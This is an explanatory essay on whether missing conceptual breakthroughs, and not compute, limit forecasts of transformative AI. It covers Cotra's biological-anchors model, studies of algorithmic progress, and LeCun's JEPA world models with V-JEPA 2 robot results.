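# Missing conceptual breakthroughs as the bottleneck on transformative AI timelines

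## Forecasting AI by compute, and the claim that ideas are missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Researchers disagree by decades about when it will arrive, in good part because they disagree about whether it requires new ideas. Some expect more computing power and steady refinement of current methods to be enough. Others think those methods lack something basic that nobody has invented yet, and that extra hardware cannot make up for it.

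An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or something of similar consequence, arrives. A headline such as "AGI by 2040" usually gives only the median, the date with half the probability on either side, but the rest of the distribution matters at least as much here. The research group Epoch AI compared published forecasts and found that models based on historical base rates put far more probability on very distant dates than models based on trends in compute. It interpreted those long tails as futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

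Many timelines concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her definition is slightly broader than AGI, because a system with odd gaps in its abilities could still meet it if it automated enough work.

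### The three steps of a compute-based forecast

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). To forecast AGI from compute, researchers estimate how much AGI would need, project how much developers will be able to afford each year, and find the first year in which they can afford enough.

The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have a transformative effect if it were copied and put to work everywhere. In a guide to her method, Epoch AI gives some reasons for treating compute as the bottleneck. Compute can be measured in a standard unit, unlike ideas. Many of the algorithms that succeeded in the past decade or so were much older, and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute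 to run them. Compute had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown 44-fold since 2012.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much compute it would take to "train" something comparable. That question can be interpreted in several ways, so she gave each interpretation a weight.

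| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Rough median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
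| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks, months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

The neural network rows carry most of the weight, and they come from one formula:

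Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses to process as much data as a human takes in during one second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how the number of training examples needed grows with P; α is about 0.8, so it grows a little more slowly than P. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

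If the model needs about ten examples per parameter and each takes one second, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁵, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is close to the short-horizon row. If each example takes a million seconds (about twelve days), the compute requirement is a million times larger. Cotra called H, the time per example, her biggest source of uncertainty.

For the affordability step, Cotra extended three trends. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, levelling off after a million-fold fall. Spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Combining all this, she got roughly an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to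 avoid false precision.

### Where ideas enter the calculation

New ideas appear in this forecast mainly as the third trend, a smooth yearly gain in efficiency. Cotra knew this was a simplification. In a passage reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), she distinguished incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which makes it feasible to train a transformative model when that had been practically impossible.

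For the incremental part, Cotra relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, partly because researchers can tune their methods directly to a fixed image test but not to a task that no system has yet learned.

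The last row of the table covers the possibility that a breakthrough is needed. Cotra gave a 10% chance that no anchor would work with the methods of 2020. She thought 25% was defensible but did not see how anyone would defend 50%. If no anchor worked, she assumed there would be no transformative AI for the rest of the century, and this assumption accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points that her forecast leaves for "after 2100 or never". The calculation does not model whether or when a new idea would make transformative AI possible.

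Someone who believes that ideas are missing can accept every trend in hardware and spending and still reject Cotra's 10%. Cotra granted that the models of 2020 did not clearly show an ability to learn new skills quickly, but she found it plausible that they were simply too small and needed more compute. A sceptic takes the same weakness as a sign that a different method is needed.

The efficiency trend was the weakest part of the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it) grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's approach implied 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. The blog's explanation is that AlexNet's test was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. Ordinary improvement came much faster than Cotra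 expected, which is evidence against the view that the field was short of useful ideas in general. It is weaker evidence about whether one particular idea is missing, because a method can need less compute every year and still be limited in what it can achieve.

Even the yearly rate is hard to determine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates in which the compute or cost for a given result halves every six to eight months, and argues that their agreement is illusory because they measure different things.

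Newer forecasts have mostly dropped the comparison with the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. It extends the trend in those lengths, then adjusts it for limits on compute and for AI's growing help with AI research. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to progress toward AGI than extra training compute does. Progress in ideas matters more in this model than in Cotra's, though it is still modelled as a rate.

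### How developers make today's leading systems

Understanding what critics say is missing requires knowing how developers now train AI. A neural network is a large web of simple units. The strengths of the connections between them, called parameters, are adjustable and start out random. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 lay summary of Cotra's method, Karnofsky describes training as a massive amount of trial and error: the network receives an example, makes a guess and receives the right answer, and then a procedure adjusts the parameters so that a similar guess will be better next time. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further through feedback and trial and error.

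Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the network reads an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next word or fragment of a word. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and a good deal of what people would call reasoning, so the model learns these too. Almost all such models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, data and parameters with largely known methods, and for several years it mostly meant making pretraining bigger.

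Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At first the scores came largely from people's ratings of answers, and this training turned text predictors into usable chatbots around 2022. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the model by checking the final answer or running the code, so the model can practise on a very large number of problems. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out their working at length before they answer. This uses extra compute when the model is run, which researchers call test-time compute.

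An agent is such a model inside a program that lets it run commands, search the web, edit files, look at the results and decide what to do next, sometimes for many hours. It can keep notes, but its parameters normally don't change after training, so whatever it works out is later lost unless it was written down.

### What these systems can do in December 2026

The argument about missing ideas began when AI systems were much weaker, and readers who picture the chatbots of 2023 will misjudge it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) describes success on very large tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be a decent amount faster.

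AI also produces new mathematics. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reports that Physical Superintelligence, a startup that applies AI to science, proved a quantum conjecture. Clark thinks it is rapidly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. Anyone who believes these systems only recombine what people have already written has to explain results like this one.

AI's record is uneven. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematics breakthrough at OpenAI and an explosion in AI revenue as evidence, alongside AI's continuing struggle to run a business. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and is among the firmest critics of LLMs, accepts that they excel at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in such work. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he gave physical counterexamples: no robot can do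 a new task without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, relaying a Korea Herald report).

### The opposing claim and its best-known holders

The simplest version of the claim is that systems built by present methods will not reach AGI, however much compute developers buy, until someone has a new idea. If so, the date of AGI depends on when someone has that idea, which cannot be predicted from the growth of data centres.

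Karnofsky considered a version of this objection in 2021 and thought it might be right, though he would not have bet on it. He argued that a forecast like Cotra's would be too early only if researchers could not make the needed breakthrough within the decades it covers, even with money and talent rapidly entering the field. This argument is weaker against forecasts of AGI within a few years, because they leave much less time to find what is missing.

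Three names come up most often:

- LeCun, who left Meta to found the startup AMI Labs, calls LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, and expects the next advance to come from "world models" that predict how the physical world will change, including in response to a system's own actions.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do not reliably apply a rule to cases far from their training data.
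- François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills and thinks that scaling up pretraining does not supply it.

Critics who think ideas are missing disagree about what should come next. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from within deep learning, but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

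## What the argument claims, and what counts as a breakthrough

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet each have a different missing idea in mind. People who conclude from views like theirs that AGI is remote usually reason in five steps:

1. AGI needs some capability X, which today's systems lack.
2. Scaling known methods will not produce X at any feasible cost.
3. So X needs a new idea.
4. Nobody can buy a new idea or put it on a schedule.
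5. So AGI is probably far off.

The first four statements could all be true and AGI could still arrive in three years, because someone might have the missing idea soon. If nobody can schedule an idea, its date is hard to predict but not necessarily late. The conclusion needs a further claim about how long ideas of this kind take. Suppose the chance of finding the idea is the same every year. Two people who accept the first four statements could still disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 10%, which would make the chance of finding it within a decade 18% or 65%. Astral Codex Ten makes the same objection, arguing that even if LLMs can never become AGI, the date depends on how much of a new paradigm is needed.

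Some prominent researchers accept the need for new ideas without concluding that transformative AI is far away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, so his investors presumably don't expect to wait generations for the results of that research.

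The earlier steps have gaps too. Humans may need X for a job that an AI could do some other way. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI might automate most AI research without learning on the job as people do, because developers could update the model often, give it huge files of notes and pool the experience of all its copies. Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2, because X might come from an old idea that nobody has tried at scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, if scaling stalled, the leading companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. That is a guess about which ideas are already available, but if it is right, companies could schedule at least part of the search for X.

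### What counts as a conceptual breakthrough

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible what no feasible amount of resources would have achieved with the old methods. The Median Group, which built a timelines model on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights, used a looser definition. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group as defining an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves capacity without using more resources. Under that definition, an advance that cut training costs by a tenth could qualify.

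The stricter definition excludes three things that people often call breakthroughs. The first is an engineering gain, which does the same job faster or more reliably. FlashAttention reorganises a calculation inside the transformer so that it gives the same mathematical result faster on the same chips. The second is a startling result that comes from a larger budget. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor and much more capable. The third is an old idea that starts to work. Neural networks did so in the 2010s because of faster computers and data from the web, according to Mind Matters' *How Can We Make Genuine Progress on AI?* (2023).

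The definition is hard to apply because what is feasible depends on the budget and the year, and people rarely test abandoned methods with a modern budget to see how well they would have worked.

### Four cases

Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates how each parameter in a neural network contributed to an error. The obvious alternative is to nudge one parameter, run the network again and see whether the answer improves. A network with a billion parameters would need a billion runs for each adjustment. Backpropagation gets all the information from one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few runs. No feasible amount of computation could make up that difference, so backpropagation is a clear breakthrough.

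Several people worked out backpropagation before a 1986 paper made it widely known. Contemporaries took notice, but it took decades and far more compute to show what the method could do. Compute may not have been the only thing missing. Cohen argues in *There's Only One Idea In AI* that a paper in 1995 could have advanced the field by decades by proposing a simple function, now called ReLU, that keeps the training signal from fading in deep networks. The function's value is easy to see in hindsight, and the computers of 1995 could have demonstrated it only on small problems.

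Contemporaries misjudged the transformer more than any other case. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language processing researchers about the period. Ellie Pavlick remembered one of the inventors presenting the design at a 2017 workshop, where the audience mainly concluded, "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy's team decided its success wouldn't last. Ray Mooney, a professor in Texas, was lukewarm when his reading group discussed the paper, partly because its central attention mechanism was already familiar, though one of his students thought it looked like a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer the wrong model of language, but he hadn't realised what it would do with a lot of data. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the original experiments ran on one machine with eight chips and used less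 than a thousandth of the compute that later went into GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of answers, looked like a breakthrough mostly because of ChatGPT. One researcher told Quanta Magazine that many of the field's problems "just disappeared" in a day. The technique was about five years old when ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 had shown many of the underlying abilities without it in 2020, when users could teach the model a new task in three or four lines of text. Whether RLHF passes the test depends on the achievement, since it looks much more like a breakthrough in following instructions than in knowing things.

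Using reinforcement learning to train models in chain-of-thought reasoning combined two known techniques, having a model write out its working and rewarding it for correct answers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. The industry recognised its importance almost at once. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months with o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way.

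Compute probably mattered here as well. Training can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models stop improving much earlier. Forethought finds this suggestive but not conclusive. By one estimate, the whole step was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. Developers do buy increases of that size, so by that estimate the step would not meet the strict definition. But the estimate is an average, and some mathematics problems may be ones that no affordable amount of extra pretraining would have solved.

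### One breakthrough or thirty-six

Counts of AI's breakthroughs so far vary widely. Cohen's title puts the number at one. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* counts four and connects each to a new source of data, and Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks since the 1950s. Barnett found 36 pretraining innovations behind just two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The 36 include both the transformer and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling numbers between layers.

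None of these counts is wrong, but they imply very different rates. Six landmarks in about seventy years is roughly one every twelve years, while Barnett's examples, mostly from the past decade, work out to several a year. "AGI is two breakthroughs away" could therefore mean about 25 years or a few months. A forecaster has to count the missing ideas at the same level of detail as the past ones, which is difficult because nobody knows in advance whether "continual learning" will be one large idea or twenty small ones. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* also raises the possibility that there will be no distinct breakthroughs to count, only a long grind after which nobody can say what the key insights were.

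### How much came from a few changes

Judging ideas by their effect avoids some of this. Grace's 2013 survey of fields such as chess, go and physics simulation, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from its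 predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

To explain the gap between 7.9 and 22,000, the researchers trained each design at a range of sizes. A model's avoidable error falls roughly in proportion to C^−b, where C is compute and b measures how quickly error falls as compute increases. If two designs have the same b, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every size. The transformer has a larger b than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with scale: about 8-fold at an easy target, 29-fold at a harder one and an estimated 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 have barely changed b.

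Extending these curves to a 2023 training run of about 10²² FLOP gives the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| "Chinchilla" rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

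The Chinchilla change, second on the list, is an odd candidate for a conceptual breakthrough because it was a correction. A 2022 study fixed a 2020 rule that had led developers to train models on too little data for their size.

The result also changes how to interpret the efficiency trends that forecasters extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year and invent nothing. Their algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a basic transformer. Part of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas may be the growing benefit of one idea from 2017 as compute increases.

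The exact numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360, though the share from scale-dependent changes is close to 90% in both versions. Forethought cites later work in which a third change also produces larger gains at larger scale. This change splits a model into specialised parts and runs only a few of them at a time.

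Better training data, which their experiments left out, also accounts for a large part of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports small-scale tests in which data improvements between 2019 and 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while changes to the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it fits the view that model design has brought only modest efficiency gains since then. It probably understates the value of the work on model design, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

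Both sides of the argument can use this. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refinements, which supports critics who say that tinkering with LLMs won't be enough. But the transformer looked ordinary when it was introduced in 2017, and its advantage grew only as training compute did. The researchers also think some algorithms could do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. If the missing idea is like that, someone may already have published it without its importance being recognized.

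The transformer also shows that whether an idea counts as a breakthrough or an efficiency gain can depend on the size of the model. In 2017 a lab could have matched a small transformer by spending about 77 times as much on an LSTM, which was affordable for a small model. But a developer already spending all it can on its largest model can't spend several hundred times more.

### The limits that fell

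Step 2 is the claim that scaling won't produce X. The most common objection is that people have said this many times before and been wrong. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo wrote that the past ten years had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome".

The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine give examples. Around 2019, many of them assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 model, without new breakthroughs. Sam Bowman, who checked entries for a leading benchmark, noticed that improvements increasingly came from using old or simple ideas at larger scale. When GPT-3 came out, Yejin Choi found its common-sense knowledge about two-thirds good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless. Christopher Potts gave GPT-3 logic questions to show his colleagues that it was a party trick, but had to admit he was wrong.

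This record is real evidence, but it bears more on the conclusion than on step 2. Common sense improved with scale. Reasoning improved a great deal after developers changed the training method, so a critic who said in 2022 that bigger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough was at least partly right. But the new method arrived within two years. The history best supports the claim that limits tend not to last long, whether scaling or a new idea removes them.

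Critics reply that the limits AI has already overcome may have been the easy ones, because developers work on what they can measure and improve, leaving the hardest problems until last. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defines AGI as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He observes that the field still doesn't have it, despite repeatedly solving what looked like the last obstacles, among them general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning. If someone had shown him the Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concludes that his earlier idea of what intelligence requires was too narrow, so it is fair to revise the criteria for AGI somewhat. He still expects AGI within a decade or two.

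Benchmarks may also exaggerate how far AI has overcome these limits. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes developers optimising directly for the measures they use to judge progress. Companies pay experts to write questions and example answers for the skills the tests cover. Epoch AI thinks this warrants only slightly more scepticism about benchmark scores, because models generalise to some extent. The worry also has less force now that AI proves open conjectures, since developers could not have bought those answers in advance.

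It has more force for learning efficiently, where models can get good test scores through sheer quantity of practice. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel doubted that models had come to need much less data to master a subject over the past few years. He thought developers had mostly given them more and better data. Kokotajlo is generally impatient with talk of limits, but he finds two especially plausible, data efficiency and continual learning. He wouldn't be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, though he also thinks it plausible that both are only a few years away.

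## World models: LeCun's case that language models cannot plan in the physical world

LeCun also argues from how little experience people need to learn a new skill. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems fall short of human reliability even after millions of simulated trials. He answers that the teenager already has a world model. New drivers know without trying it that taking a bend too fast is dangerous, while a system that learns only by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn this.

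People build most of this model by watching. In roughly their first year, infants learn that hidden objects still exist, that objects don't teleport or change shape, and that unsupported objects fall. LeCun thinks common sense is a collection of such models, which a person or animal uses to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

### What he thinks language models lack

According to LeCun, much of this knowledge is not in any text, because people learn it from the physical world and rarely need to write it down. He was still making the point in July 2026, when, Dina reports, he told a Paris conference that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

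The obvious remedy is to train on video, but LeCun objects to doing this the way developers train LLMs. An LLM handles uncertainty by giving every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. That works because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Early video models that could make only one prediction produced blurry pictures. A model that generates frames must also deal with details that nobody could predict, such as leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond. LeCun thinks this wastes enormous resources on things that don't matter.

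His other objection is about planning, which requires a system to imagine several courses of action, predict where each would lead and choose the best. In 2022 LeCun thought LLMs could reason only in very limited ways, and that giving them a new goal while they were running was essentially impossible.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen rather than the pixels. Suppose x is a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is a clip of the same car a few seconds later.

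1. A neural network called an encoder turns x into a list of numbers, sₓ, known as a representation. Ideally these numbers capture the car's position, speed and direction, and ignore the trees.
2. Another encoder turns y into a representation, s_y.
3. A predictor tries to work out s_y from sₓ. It can also take a small extra input, z, for whatever x doesn't reveal, such as whether the car turns left or right.
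4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the prediction error:

Error = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

D measures the distance between two representations. The formula contains no pixels, so the encoders can drop details that are hard to predict.

That freedom means the encoders could output the same numbers for every clip. The predictor's error would then be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A simple pixel predictor can't collapse this way, because it can't change the video it must match.

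One way to prevent collapse is to train the system to give mismatched clips a high error. LeCun thinks this is impractical for long representations, because the number of mismatched clips needed may grow exponentially. He prefers to force the representations to carry information. VICReg does this with two penalties, calculated over a batch of clips. One applies when a number in the representation varies too little from clip to clip. The other applies when different numbers rise and fall together, since they would then be recording the same thing. The extra input z also needs a limit, because if it could hold as much information as s_y, the predictor could copy the answer from z and ignore x.

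### How it chooses an action

For planning, the predictor must also take the system's own actions into account. Given the current state s₀ and an action a₀, it predicts the next state s₁, then uses s₁ and a₁ to predict s₂, and so on. A cost function C gives each predicted state a number, which is lower for states closer to the goal. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

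The system starts with a tentative sequence of actions, predicts the results, changes the actions to lower the total cost and repeats this until it finds a good plan. It then carries out only the first action or two, looks at what happened and plans again. Because this is slow, LeCun suggests training a second network to imitate the planner's choices, so that a practised skill no longer needs deliberate planning.

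Engineers have controlled machines in this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the predictive model and part of the cost function. He says that almost all the ideas in his paper are old and that he is mainly proposing a way to combine them. Combining known ideas could be a matter of engineering rather than a conceptual breakthrough.

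Some parts of LeCun's design don't exist yet, though. People planning a trip to work first decide to drive to the station and catch a train, then fill in the details as they go, rather than working out every muscle movement in advance. To plan this way, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs, with the upper ones making rougher predictions over longer periods. He called planning at several levels a largely unsolved problem, and he left open how a system would learn to divide a task into subgoals. If his programme needs a conceptual breakthrough, it is probably in this kind of planning.

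### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of these ideas on a robot. The team, which was based at Meta and included LeCun, first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, plus a million still images. The system had to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. To prevent collapse, they generated the target representations with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training could not adjust directly to make the targets easier to predict.

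They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The videos had no labels showing what the task was or whether the attempt succeeded.

The team tested the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They gave the robot a photograph of the goal. In the version they timed, the planner sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the outcome of each and measured how far each prediction was from the representation of the photograph. It used the best candidates to generate another 800, and did this ten times before moving the arm.

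For comparison, the team tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a video generator they adapted for planning. The figures for Octo and V-JEPA 2 are averages over both labs, with ten trials of each task per lab. Cosmos ran in only one lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
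| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that a system can learn a lot about the physical world from watching, and then needs little experience with a robot. Octo had first trained on more than a million robot trajectories and still did worse than V-JEPA 2 at almost everything. The percentages are rough, since V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

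The comparison with Cosmos is less informative about whether predicting pixels is a mistake. As far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement with only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800. This shows that prediction without pixels takes much less computation, but not how well Cosmos would do with more computing power or a few years of refinement.

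V-JEPA 2 also did very little planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team divided the task into subgoals for it by providing photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues write that longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially with their length.

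### JEPA since 2025

LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. It reportedly had twelve employees at the time (heise, *World model instead of LLM*). FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI Labs' first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

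Published research has moved faster than that forecast might suggest. LeCun and several collaborators built LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal describes it as the first JEPA that trains stably end to end from raw pixels with only two loss terms. It plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models.

In October, Balestriero (2026) went further in *LeWAM*, training a single model to represent the world, predict it and propose actions. To prevent collapse, LeWAM spreads its representations evenly in every direction, following a bell curve. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks that need longer plans. This is a large improvement where V-JEPA 2 was weak, but the model still fails at more than half of the longer tasks.

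### World models that do predict pixels

Other researchers are building world models without giving up on detailed prediction. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article, compares several of these models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a virtual environment, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, that a user can explore for several minutes. It works much like a video-game simulator, and whoever is exploring it does the planning.

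Dreamer 4, also from DeepMind, is closer to what LeCun has in mind. It learned how the game *Minecraft* works from recordings of people playing, then improved its play by practising inside the model it had learned. It can mine diamonds in newly generated worlds, which requires thousands of actions, including gathering materials and making tools. That is a much longer task than moving a cup, but *Minecraft* is a much simpler world than a kitchen, and DeepMind could draw on huge numbers of recordings.

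Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, doubts that a world model should compress reality as heavily as LeCun wants. Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so his approach and LeCun's have more in common than their disagreement suggests. Unlike LeCun, Hafner thinks his field already has the core framework for useful household robots and now needs data, computing power and large-scale deployment. If he is right, world models were a missing conceptual breakthrough that researchers have already made.

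Companies are now offering generative models to robot makers. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. Runway released the model for anyone to download in November 2026. Its launch partners make a humanoid for moving heavy loads, an industrial arm and a packing station for warehouses. This shows commercial interest in the approach, though it is too early to know how reliably the robots will work.

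### The object on the table

In 2022 LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know, for example, that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. "There's no text in the world I believe that explains this," he said. GPT-4, released the following year, answered correctly when asked what happens to the object.

LeCun was wrong about what text can teach. A model can learn regularities, such as that an object on a table moves with the table, from many descriptions of related events, even if no sentence states them.

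LeCun's present argument is narrower. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs still lack a *reliable* grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. His main evidence was again that robots struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Describing what happens to a cup and picking it up are different abilities, so GPT-4's answer doesn't settle whether LLMs have that grasp.

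Driving is a more doubtful example. LeCun is right that no car can drive itself everywhere, but Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020 and now does so in several American cities. Those cars operate in areas the company has prepared for, and they needed far more training than a teenager, which supports LeCun's point about how efficiently people learn. The cars are weaker evidence that machines can't drive well until someone invents a better world model.

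Robots are the better test, but their failures have several possible causes. Developers trained LLMs on a large share of everything people have put online, and nothing comparable exists for the movements of robot hands. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. Hafner would blame the shortage of data, and LeCun would reply that a better design wouldn't need so much, though his own systems haven't passed the test either. Both explanations fit the clumsiness of today's robots. We could better judge between them if we knew whether models like Praxis-1 will keep improving as companies collect more robot data or level off well short of a ten-year-old's abilities.

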